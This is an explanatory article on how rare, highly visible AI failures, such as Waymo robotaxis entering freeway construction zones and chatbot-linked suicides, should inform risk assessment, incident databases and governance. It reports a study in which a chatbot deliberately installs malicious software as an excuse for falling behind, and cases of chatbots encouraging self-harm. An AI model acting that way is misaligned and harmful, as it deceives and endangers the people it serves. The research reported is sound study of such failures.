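# How rare, highly visible AI failures should inform risk assessment and governance

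## What a visible AI failure can be evidence for

A visible AI failure is one that becomes widely known through news coverage, a shared video, a lawsuit or a regulator's order. Examples include a robotaxi driving into a construction zone and a suicide after thousands of messages to a chatbot. Such events make up a tiny share of the trips and conversations that AI systems handle, but people constantly cite them in arguments about how dangerous AI is, how fast companies should deploy it and what governments should require. How much one failure can settle depends on the claim it is meant to support, and people often cite the same failure to support different claims.

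### Three cars on Route 101

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Separately, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding up traffic. A driver filmed the second event, and the video became popular on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo said the recent events had caused no injuries or collisions.

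A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the agency issued its order because Waymo's cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", even after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo pointed to its averages. The company says that over more than 270 million miles, its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that passengers should not expect perfection. He was also wary of the averages, because Waymo's cars and software keep changing and many of those miles may have been driven with older versions.

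A fourth interpretation was already circulating by then. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in a similar way in the spring, and the safety engineer Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, took those incidents as a sign of how the company handles safety problems. Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for problems with flooded roads, stopped school buses and now construction zones, and each time more failures followed.

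The dispute is over what the cars' behavior is evidence for, with little disagreement about what they did. Sorting it out requires a few terms.

### Incidents, hazards and rates

An *incident* here means an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A *hazard* is an event or condition in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm. A *near miss* is a failure that would have caused harm if not for luck or a late safeguard. If Waymo is right that its cars hurt nobody and hit nothing, the Burlingame entries were a hazard, not an incident. Whether they were also a near miss depends on how close the cars came to a crew or a machine and what stopped them.

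*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the main definitions of an AI incident differ. The European Union's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, require that harm has happened, while the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue built mainly from news reports, also includes "near harm" events. The paper also notes that whether a recurring failure is one incident or many remains unsettled.

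The spring events can defensibly be counted as thirteen, one or zero, depending on whether one counts construction-zone entries, database incidents or injuries mentioned in Waymo's recall filing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists thirteen entries into freeway construction zones: one on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, then seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Its chronology mentions no injuries. The AI Incident Database's *Construction workers* page groups all thirteen as a single incident and counts construction workers among those harmed. The OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, carries the label "AI Incident" and the harm type "physical (injury)", though the only reason given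 is that "harm or risk of harm" had occurred or was imminent.

*Severity* is how bad a harm is or, for a hazard, how bad it could have been. At Burlingame the actual severity was nil but the potential severity was high, because cars at freeway speed endanger road crews. *Salience* is how easily people notice and remember an event, whatever its frequency. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and Koopman identifies one car's entry as the event that drew the press. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) opens with a summary featuring a rider who thought they would die and whom Waymo offered three free rides. Readers will remember that detail more easily than "thirteen events", but it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

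Estimating how often a harm occurs requires knowing the *exposure*, the amount of use in which it could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Dividing the number of harms by the exposure gives a rate, *harm per exposure*, which a raw count does not show. The hard part is choosing the denominator. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, but a car can enter a closed freeway lane only when it is on a freeway and near a closure. An earlier version of the company's safety page (March 2026) compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and even an excellent record there would not rule out a poor one at freeway roadworks.

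### Possibility, diagnosis, forecast

At its simplest, a failure can prove that something can happen. One true case is enough, and no amount of uneventful use weakens that proof. Its strength depends on how well investigators have established that the event took place, that the AI system was in operation, and that the system's behaviour was connected to the harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. Suicides after chatbot conversations show why that link needs attention. Nobody doubts the deaths, but the lawsuits that followed, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them, allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. Until someone establishes that contribution, these cases prove less than their prominence suggests.

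Proof that a failure is possible is also narrow. The Burlingame entries provide no evidence about chatbots and little about other companies' cars. They are most useful against a specific belief that something cannot happen, or no longer can. According to NHTSA's recall report, every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had received new software by 29 June that better recognized freeway construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Anyone who thought the update had ended such entries was wrong by 5 November, and showing this requires neither statistics nor knowledge of why the three cars went in.

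Using a failure to diagnose a weakness in how people and institutions have adopted AI requires reconstructing its causes. This means tracing what Hoffmann calls the "chain of harm", the series of events from a system's deployment to the harmful outcome. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm by studying more than 200 AIID incidents, then checked them against a random set of 200. Three involve intent to harm: systems designed to cause it, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are errors by the AI system, failures of human oversight, and *integration harm*, which comes from how a system is fitted into its setting, even when the system works as designed. Remedies do not transfer well between mechanisms. For instance, security measures help against misuse and attacks but do not address integration harm.

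Part of this causal chain is on record for the spring entries. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place. A month later, in the Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. One can attribute the episode to an engineering fault in the software or, like Koopman, include the decision to return to the freeway and attribute it to the company's checking. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which step, if changed, would have kept the cars out. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve the kind of records this takes, including system logs, documented safeguards, oversight arrangements and how someone approved the release. A passenger's video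 contains almost none of this information, so a very famous failure can be a poor basis for diagnosis.

Using a failure as a forecast means inferring that similar or worse failures will follow. The case alone cannot support that inference, because it shows only what has already happened. There must also be a reason to expect the mechanism to persist or grow, such as a cause that is still in place, expanding use, or operators' plans to give similar systems more to do. Burlingame provides some reason, since the entries resumed after a recall and a software update. But California's ban removed the exposure in that state, Waymo removed it elsewhere, and the software will presumably change again before the cars return. Reimer's point about changing software applies here too, since the changes make both old failures and old safe miles a weaker guide. Anyone making a forecast also has to specify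 what it predicts, such as the rate of failures or the total number. If Waymo halved its rate of entries per freeway mile but drove five times as many freeway miles, there would be two and a half times as many entries.

An invented case shows how far these uses can come apart. A hospital has an AI system that reads faxed prescriptions. One evening it takes a faint "1.0 mg" for "10 mg", a nurse gives the dose, and the patient falls gravely ill. The hospital keeps the fax, the system's log and the nurse's notes, so the facts are beyond dispute. As proof that such a system can bring about a tenfold overdose, the case could hardly be better. Suppose, though, that this was the last hospital still faxing prescriptions, and that it scrapped its fax machines the following week. The mechanism then has nowhere left to operate, and the case gives almost no reason to expect another such overdose. Now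 suppose instead that four hundred hospitals go on faxing prescriptions to the same system. The forecast turns grim, although nothing about the patient, the fax or the log is different. (Why the nurse did not question the dose is a matter for diagnosis, and the log will not answer it.)

### Attitudes to the vivid case

There are good reasons to judge AI risk by rates rather than vivid cases. Hoffmann warns that the AIID over-represents whatever grabs attention because it depends on journalism. A regulator who responds to the most visible failures may restrict a system that injures fewer people than the drivers who would replace it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study that supports Waymo's own safety claims. But calculating a rate requires an exposure figure, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that none is public for most kinds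 of AI harm.

Others treat a failure as evidence about the organisation behind it. Koopman argues that Waymo's way of validating quick fixes has failed repeatedly and that its recalls came only after prominent news stories. Koopman concedes that the link between the stories and the recalls is a correlation. A low crash rate does not answer this complaint, because a company can have safe cars on average and still be slow to learn, and that slowness will matter more when a worse fault appears.

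Some people regard certain failures as *warning shots*, limited failures that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. This is a forecast, and it depends on the small failure and the large one sharing a cause. A more pessimistic view is that the worst dangers may give no visible warning. A catastrophe might happen without any smaller failures of its kind before it, or the harm might never take the form of a distinct event. Hoffmann mentions the effects of over-reliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships, which rarely appear as individual incidents. On this view, a lack of visible failures offers little reassurance, and a policy that waits for them will act too late.

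These attitudes conflict less than the people who hold them tend to assume. Someone can believe that rates should be used to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers this year, and also think that Waymo's recalls reveal a weak process or that some future system could do great damage without warning.

### Three meanings of "rare"

Almost everyone in these disputes agrees that visible failures are rare, and the agreement is partly an illusion. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how much use there is, and how often use leads to harm. In simplified form:

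recorded harms = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Harm from an AI system can be rare per use but common in total. If a chatbot does serious harm in one conversation in a million, and people hold a billion conversations with it each week, it does serious harm a thousand times a week. If one in five hundred of those harms reaches the news, the public hears of two a week. The opposite is just as possible. If surgeons have tried a surgical system forty times and four patients were injured, the system has harmed few people in total, but one injury in every ten uses is an alarming rate.

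A passenger deciding whether to get in wants to know the risk of harm per use, while a health ministry planning services wants the total harm. A newspaper reader has neither figure, only the harms that somebody recorded, which can be far fewer than the harms that occurred, even for a closely watched company. Hazards can also go unreported. In May, the well-known story was about one Waymo car in one construction zone. When Waymo issued a recall in June, the reported number of such entries was thirteen.

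## How failures get into the record

Most published counts of AI failures come from databases that draw on news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues were writing in 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) listed 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* tells readers to treat its entries as "public incidents", because AI had no equivalent of the compulsory reporting in American aviation. A harm has to get through several stages before it becomes a public incident, and many harms do not get through all of them.

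### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm and attribute it to AI. A record of it must exist and survive, and that record must reach a person who reports it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Acute harm to a consumer can pass all six within days. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini chatbot, which told a student to die in November 2024. The user sees such a reply at once, knows where it came from, and has a record of it in the conversation. A screenshot is enough to interest a journalist. By the time the company has commented, there are several articles in English for a database to collect.

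Mengesha and colleagues contrast this kind of case with a credit-scoring model that marks people down for living in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection and cannot compare it with the result of a similar applicant across the postcode boundary. Anyone who suspects unfairness may blame the bank's policy or their own income. The lender may keep the scores, but no document describes a pattern. The lender has no reason to publish one, and no applicant has the money to sue. If a local newspaper ran a story anyway, the AIID's mostly English-reading contributors might miss it. Eventually the lender replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

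Because a harm must pass all six filters to be recorded, modest differences at each one multiply. Suppose an acute harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a diffuse harm has a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 harms of each kind, about 531 acute and 16 diffuse harms would reach the database. A reader comparing entries would think acute harms were more than thirty times as common, although the two kinds were equally frequent.

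Some of these losses would persist even if every company cooperated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by editors of the database, points out that an operator's logs may be incomplete, corrupted or gone. Attribution is harder still because it means judging whether the harm would have happened without the AI system's behaviour, which may be impossible to judge when someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

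Company disclosures add very little to the record. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. They warned investors about general kinds of risk much more often, but unevenly. Filings covered the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation. Investors need to hear about harms that may cost the company money, and a harm spread thinly across the public rarely does. All 1,901 incidents had already become public by some other route, and a harm that only the company can reveal is much less likely to be recorded.

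### How the two databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began with web searches. A research assistant took keywords from an existing list of links, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. The AIID now relies on submissions. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it had received 5,866, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most contributors send in articles about AI failures that they happen to read. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident, belongs with an old one or falls outside the database's scope.

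The interests and stamina of a small group therefore affect what the AIID contains. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and found seven involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They suspect that this cluster partly reflects the choices of a few editors who submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter told the researchers that the search for articles ended when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

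AIM is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident is therefore relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries to determine whether to merge them.

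This gives AIM far greater reach than a group of volunteers has, but it also leads to errors that a human editor would probably catch. The most important error arises because AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as separate events.

### One event, many entries

News coverage of an incident can continue well beyond four days. A death may be reported when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the company settles. Newspapers also publish *composite stories*, which combine several cases to describe a trend or a general danger, and AIM's software can wrongly count one as a new incident.

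Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase in entries. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

A single entry can distort a total just as badly. The same search of the AIID produced 12 matches for 2025, with an estimated harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the matches described individual people, three described safety tests in which researchers had deliberately drawn out bad replies, and three were composites. Nearly all of the total came from two of the composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

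Conversely, the AIID's editors sometimes group many harms into one entry. One entry covers Waymo's thirteen construction-zone incursions, and another covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Some harms have no natural unit to count. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and one could count the scandal as a single incident or count each family separately.

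The databases also influence the news they collect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a post on the AIID's own blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran an article whose headline presented the post as a "study". A system that searches the news for incidents could mistake such an article for a new one.

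### Three reasons a count can rise

In the formula for recorded harms (exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded), the last term reflects a harm's chance of getting through all six filters. The formula assumes that a database lists each recorded harm exactly once. Where duplicates are common, the average number of entries per harm must replace the share recorded, and can be greater than one.

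An invented AI product shows how the three terms can pull apart.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share recorded | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Year 2 | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 7.5% | 30 |
| Year 3 | 80 million | 10 | 800 | 2.5% | 20 |

The recorded count triples between the first and second years because use has quadrupled, harm per use has halved, and journalists have become 50% more likely to report a given harm (4 × ½ × 1½ = 3). A headline saying that incidents had tripled would be accurate, even though each use has become safer. Overall harm has still grown, because twice as many people are being hurt. In the third year, reporters lose interest as the novelty wears off, and the count falls by a third even though the number of harms doubles again.

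Trends are easier to defend than totals if a database misses the same share of harms every year, because the count then grows at the same rate as the harm. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that comparisons over time can withstand stable biases. But the bias may not be stable. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, that public attention inflates AIID counts, while coverage drops as the use of AI becomes routine.

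Their own comparison has this problem. They combined several measures of AI use and several of AI incidents, and found that use grew substantially faster. The result held when they left out individual data series, but they had only three annual data points, and their incident index mixed actual harms with thwarted misuse and allegations in lawsuits. Companies also have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures in their internal systems. If journalists were losing interest in ordinary failures during those years, some of the apparent improvement would reflect a decline in coverage.

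Media attention also moves between topics. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's material into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even as the harm it covers becomes more common, because another subject is getting more coverage.

### A test against compulsory reports

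For most kinds of AI harm, nobody can check a news-based database against a fuller record, but for robotaxis in California they can. State law requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) from January 2019 to February 2025 with the DMV's collision reports, which they treated as the best available approximation to the truth.

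The two series matched poorly. The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 1 means that two series rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The square of that figure is about 0.015, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late news coverage might have explained this, so the researchers shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, 0.199, came with a two-month delay, and no shift produced a statistically significant one.

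They then applied a rule that sorts months into six phases according to the level and trend of the figures. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in a series also showed little agreement between the AIID and DMV data. It found three shifts in the AIID data and five in the DMV data, and only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024.

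One episode shows that the records can move in opposite directions. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell to almost zero. In the AIID, average incident levels were higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on the news would have had no hint that a large source of collisions was gone.

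Several features of the test make the AIID look worse than it may be. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, and the rule puts every such month in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV data never fell into that phase, so the two sources could have agreed in at most 46% of months. With so few incidents, chance would have made even a perfectly fair sample of the collisions follow the monthly totals only loosely. The AIID series also contains events that do not belong in a collision register, including allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. In addition, the paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its stated dates span 74. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution.

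Even with these caveats, the monthly AIID count is not a reliable gauge of robotaxi collisions. Journalists follow robotaxis closely, so lack of interest probably doesn't explain the mismatch. But the result can't be used to correct counts for chatbots, hiring software or credit scoring, where the filters differ and there is no comparable register. News coverage may capture some harms better. Deaths are much harder to overlook than scraped bumpers, and a comparison limited to fatal crashes might have produced a quite different result. For harms like the postcode penalty, coverage could be worse than it was for robotaxi collisions in California, with no way to measure the difference.

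The individual reports held more information than the monthly totals. Abraham and colleagues set the DMV data aside and, reading the reports with some knowledge of the industry, could pick out Waymo's early presence in California in 2016, Cruise's deployment in 2022 and its departure in 2023. This is weaker evidence than a blind test would have been, because people who already know an industry's history will recognise it more easily in the articles.

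### What the news record is still good for

A biased record can still support claims that do not require it to be representative, such as a lower bound on the number of incidents. If a database contains three well-documented cases, at least three occurred. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is plausible for broad totals, but for a specific harm it is safer to clean the data first. The 77 AIM entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025, for example, establish only three individual cases.

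A lower bound may also be so low that it gives almost no indication of scale. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated from usage data that chatbots responded badly to someone at risk in 2.4 million conversations, while the AIID held two matching cases for 2024. The two figures are compatible because almost all such conversations are private and few lead to an event that a newspaper would report.

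News reports are better suited to finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. Some did not fit existing categories, which earlier researchers had developed mainly with adults in mind, so the team added new ones such as sexualisation and compulsive use. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not have protected them. In another, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The proportions in the collection are much less reliable than the individual cases, because slow, cumulative harm to children seldom makes the news.

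The record can also show how companies and authorities respond once a failure becomes public. Relying on media coverage is less of a problem here, because the responses being studied are themselves public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 news articles from three databases to classify responses to AI incidents. It limits its conclusions to publicly documented responses, which exclude quiet repairs and private settlements.

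Richards and colleagues examined which incidents drew a response. Cases in which the same organisation had built and deployed the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response, even though the responsible company should be easier to identify in such cases. The evidence is thin, since only 48 incidents had a tagged response and many of the responses came from victims, campaigners or legislators rather than the company. Individual cases still show how responses can differ. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages to the public, the company published a blog post promising to learn from the incident. In a later case where the injured party was an organisation, Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month.

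## How people generalise from one memorable failure

Most people who hear of an AI failure judge how common such failures are from the cases they remember, rather than looking up the rate. They may then apply that impression to systems that were not involved. Psychologists have studied these habits for decades, and since about 2020 several groups have tested for them in people's judgements of AI.

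### Judging frequency from memory

People often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the *availability heuristic* in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, participants listened to a list of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants who had to say whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other participants tried to recall the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

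The availability heuristic usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It misleads when something is easy to recall for another reason, such as fame or a popular video. Someone wondering how often robotaxis fail on freeways may remember the car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol, but people rarely film uneventful trips. News at global scale makes this worse by selecting extreme cases, as *Littlewood’s Law and the Global Media* argues, and political alarm can keep a case in people's minds for longer. The heuristic can also make people underestimate harms that hardly anyone remembers, such as the postcode penalty in credit scoring.

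Even people who know the odds may give them little weight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people respond to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee had shown this pattern in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For an electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. A death after chatbot conversations is emotionally closer to the shock than to the loss of $20, so telling a frightened parent that the risk is one in a million rather than one in ten thousand may do very little to change their reaction.

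*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports a loosely related result for AI. Participants rated systems that look for people near railway tracks. A system that made no errors scored 95.8. Ratings fell when systems missed people, but beyond a certain point the number of misses hardly mattered. Systems that missed people in three images scored 66.9 and those that missed people in ten scored 62.8, which was not a significant difference. Ratings also depended heavily on where the missed person was, averaging 44.8 when the person was on the tracks right in front of the train and 84.9 when the person was far away and clear of its path. Position should affect ratings because the person in front of the train is in far more danger, but it is harder to justify rating ten misses about the same as three. Participants were responding to counts rather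 than stated probabilities, so this is not a direct test of probability neglect.

### Judging once the outcome is known

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a drawbridge, and 24% said yes. Others read that the city had declined and a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Anyone reviewing an AI failure also knows the outcome. A reader who knows that a conversation ended in suicide will find warning signs throughout the transcript, though similar phrases may appear in many conversations that ended harmlessly. Any written record of what the company thought likely beforehand is better evidence of negligence.

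*Outcome bias* leads people to judge a decision by its result, even when they know the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told participants the chances that an operation would succeed. Participants rated the surgeon's decision to operate less favourably if the patient had died, although the odds were the same. If one of the cars at Burlingame had struck a worker, Waymo's decision to return to freeways would look much worse, even though Waymo would have made it with the same information. The bias also makes people too lenient about near misses.

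Experiments conflict on whether people blame an AI itself more when the outcome is bad. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes two. In a study by Hong, 248 participants read about car accidents in which the victim either survived or died. They blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and a death increased the blame. But Stuart and Kneer, with 513 participants, found that people were less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. They explained that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. If so, a death may damage the company's reputation more than the software's.

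### From one algorithm to another

The biases above distort judgements of the system that failed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined what people conclude about other systems. It reports 13 preregistered studies (with plans recorded before data collection) involving 3,724 participants in total. Participants typically read that an algorithm or a person had made mistakes in a government service, then estimated how likely a different algorithm or person was to fail at the same work elsewhere.

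One study, with 205 participants, adapted a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week. Some participants read that an algorithm had cut this to 32 hours, and the others read that "a person" had. Those who read about the algorithm then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Kentucky's algorithm was to make wrong calculations, while the others rated a person working for Kentucky. The averages were 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). With a gap of this size, a random participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the other group roughly 60% of the time. The gap was about as large among people who had trained or worked in computing.

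Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work across the country at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people doing it at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for the gap in expected failures. In another study, the researchers told some participants that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. Among participants who weren't told this, the expected failure ratings were 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Among those who were, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

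Such inferences can themselves cause harm. People who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits if their own state used an algorithm, even when they needed the benefits.

None of the studies in the body of the article included a group that read about no failure. Some of the gap may therefore have existed beforehand, because participants expected algorithms to be worse at this work. Several of the studies gave everyone the same background error rate, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The contractor study is better evidence, because telling participants that the algorithms differed should not have removed a general distrust of algorithms. However, it also told them outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which came close to telling them what to conclude.

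Manoli and colleagues did include a neutral comparison. Their participants read about a chatbot or a human assistant that either followed procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. On a seven-point scale of how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally, the misconduct raised ratings from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The increase was larger for chatbots, but not significantly so, which Manoli and colleagues note is in tension with the earlier finding. In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and the questions concerned AIs or humans in general. This time, the misconduct worsened opinions of AIs but not of humans.

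Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but part of it may be reasonable. Participants have known many people, so they have good reason to think that one saboteur is unusual. Most have much less experience of AI systems, so a single case adds proportionally more to what they know. The scenario also involved deliberate wrongdoing, and people may generalise differently when the failure is a miscalculation.

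### Mistakes that no competent person would make

A pupil who gets a simple sum wrong is probably weak at mathematics, whereas a strong pupil may well miss a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, and call this *human projection*. In their model, people judge how hard a task is for an AI as follows:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

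The weight λ is 0 for someone who does not project human difficulty onto AI at all and 1 for someone who assumes that tasks are hard for AI exactly when they are hard for humans.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 system far weaker than current ones. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard, but participants in the laboratory experiments expected it to be. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about three points.

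Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and revised their estimate. A failure lowered estimates more if the problem was easy for humans, with a difference of 0.076 points for each point of difficulty. About 9% of people had failed the typical problem in the easy set and 77% in the hard set, so a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty had roughly twice as much influence after successes, so people were even more inclined to read too much into a success on a hard problem than into a failure on an easy one.

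The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by matching them to answers that humans have checked. All 905 participants, who were parents or expecting a child, saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that reflected misunderstandings a person might make, such as replying to a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. The other half saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as a discussion of baby food brands. The stranger errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the humanlike errors did. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was the choice of 39% of those who had seen the strange errors and 49% of those who had seen the humanlike ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3%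 of the second had used Dewey. These are only about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence on later use is much weaker than the evidence on the choice of link.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection irrational. Someone who knows nothing about how a chatbot works needs a starting point for judging it, and human performance is a familiar one.

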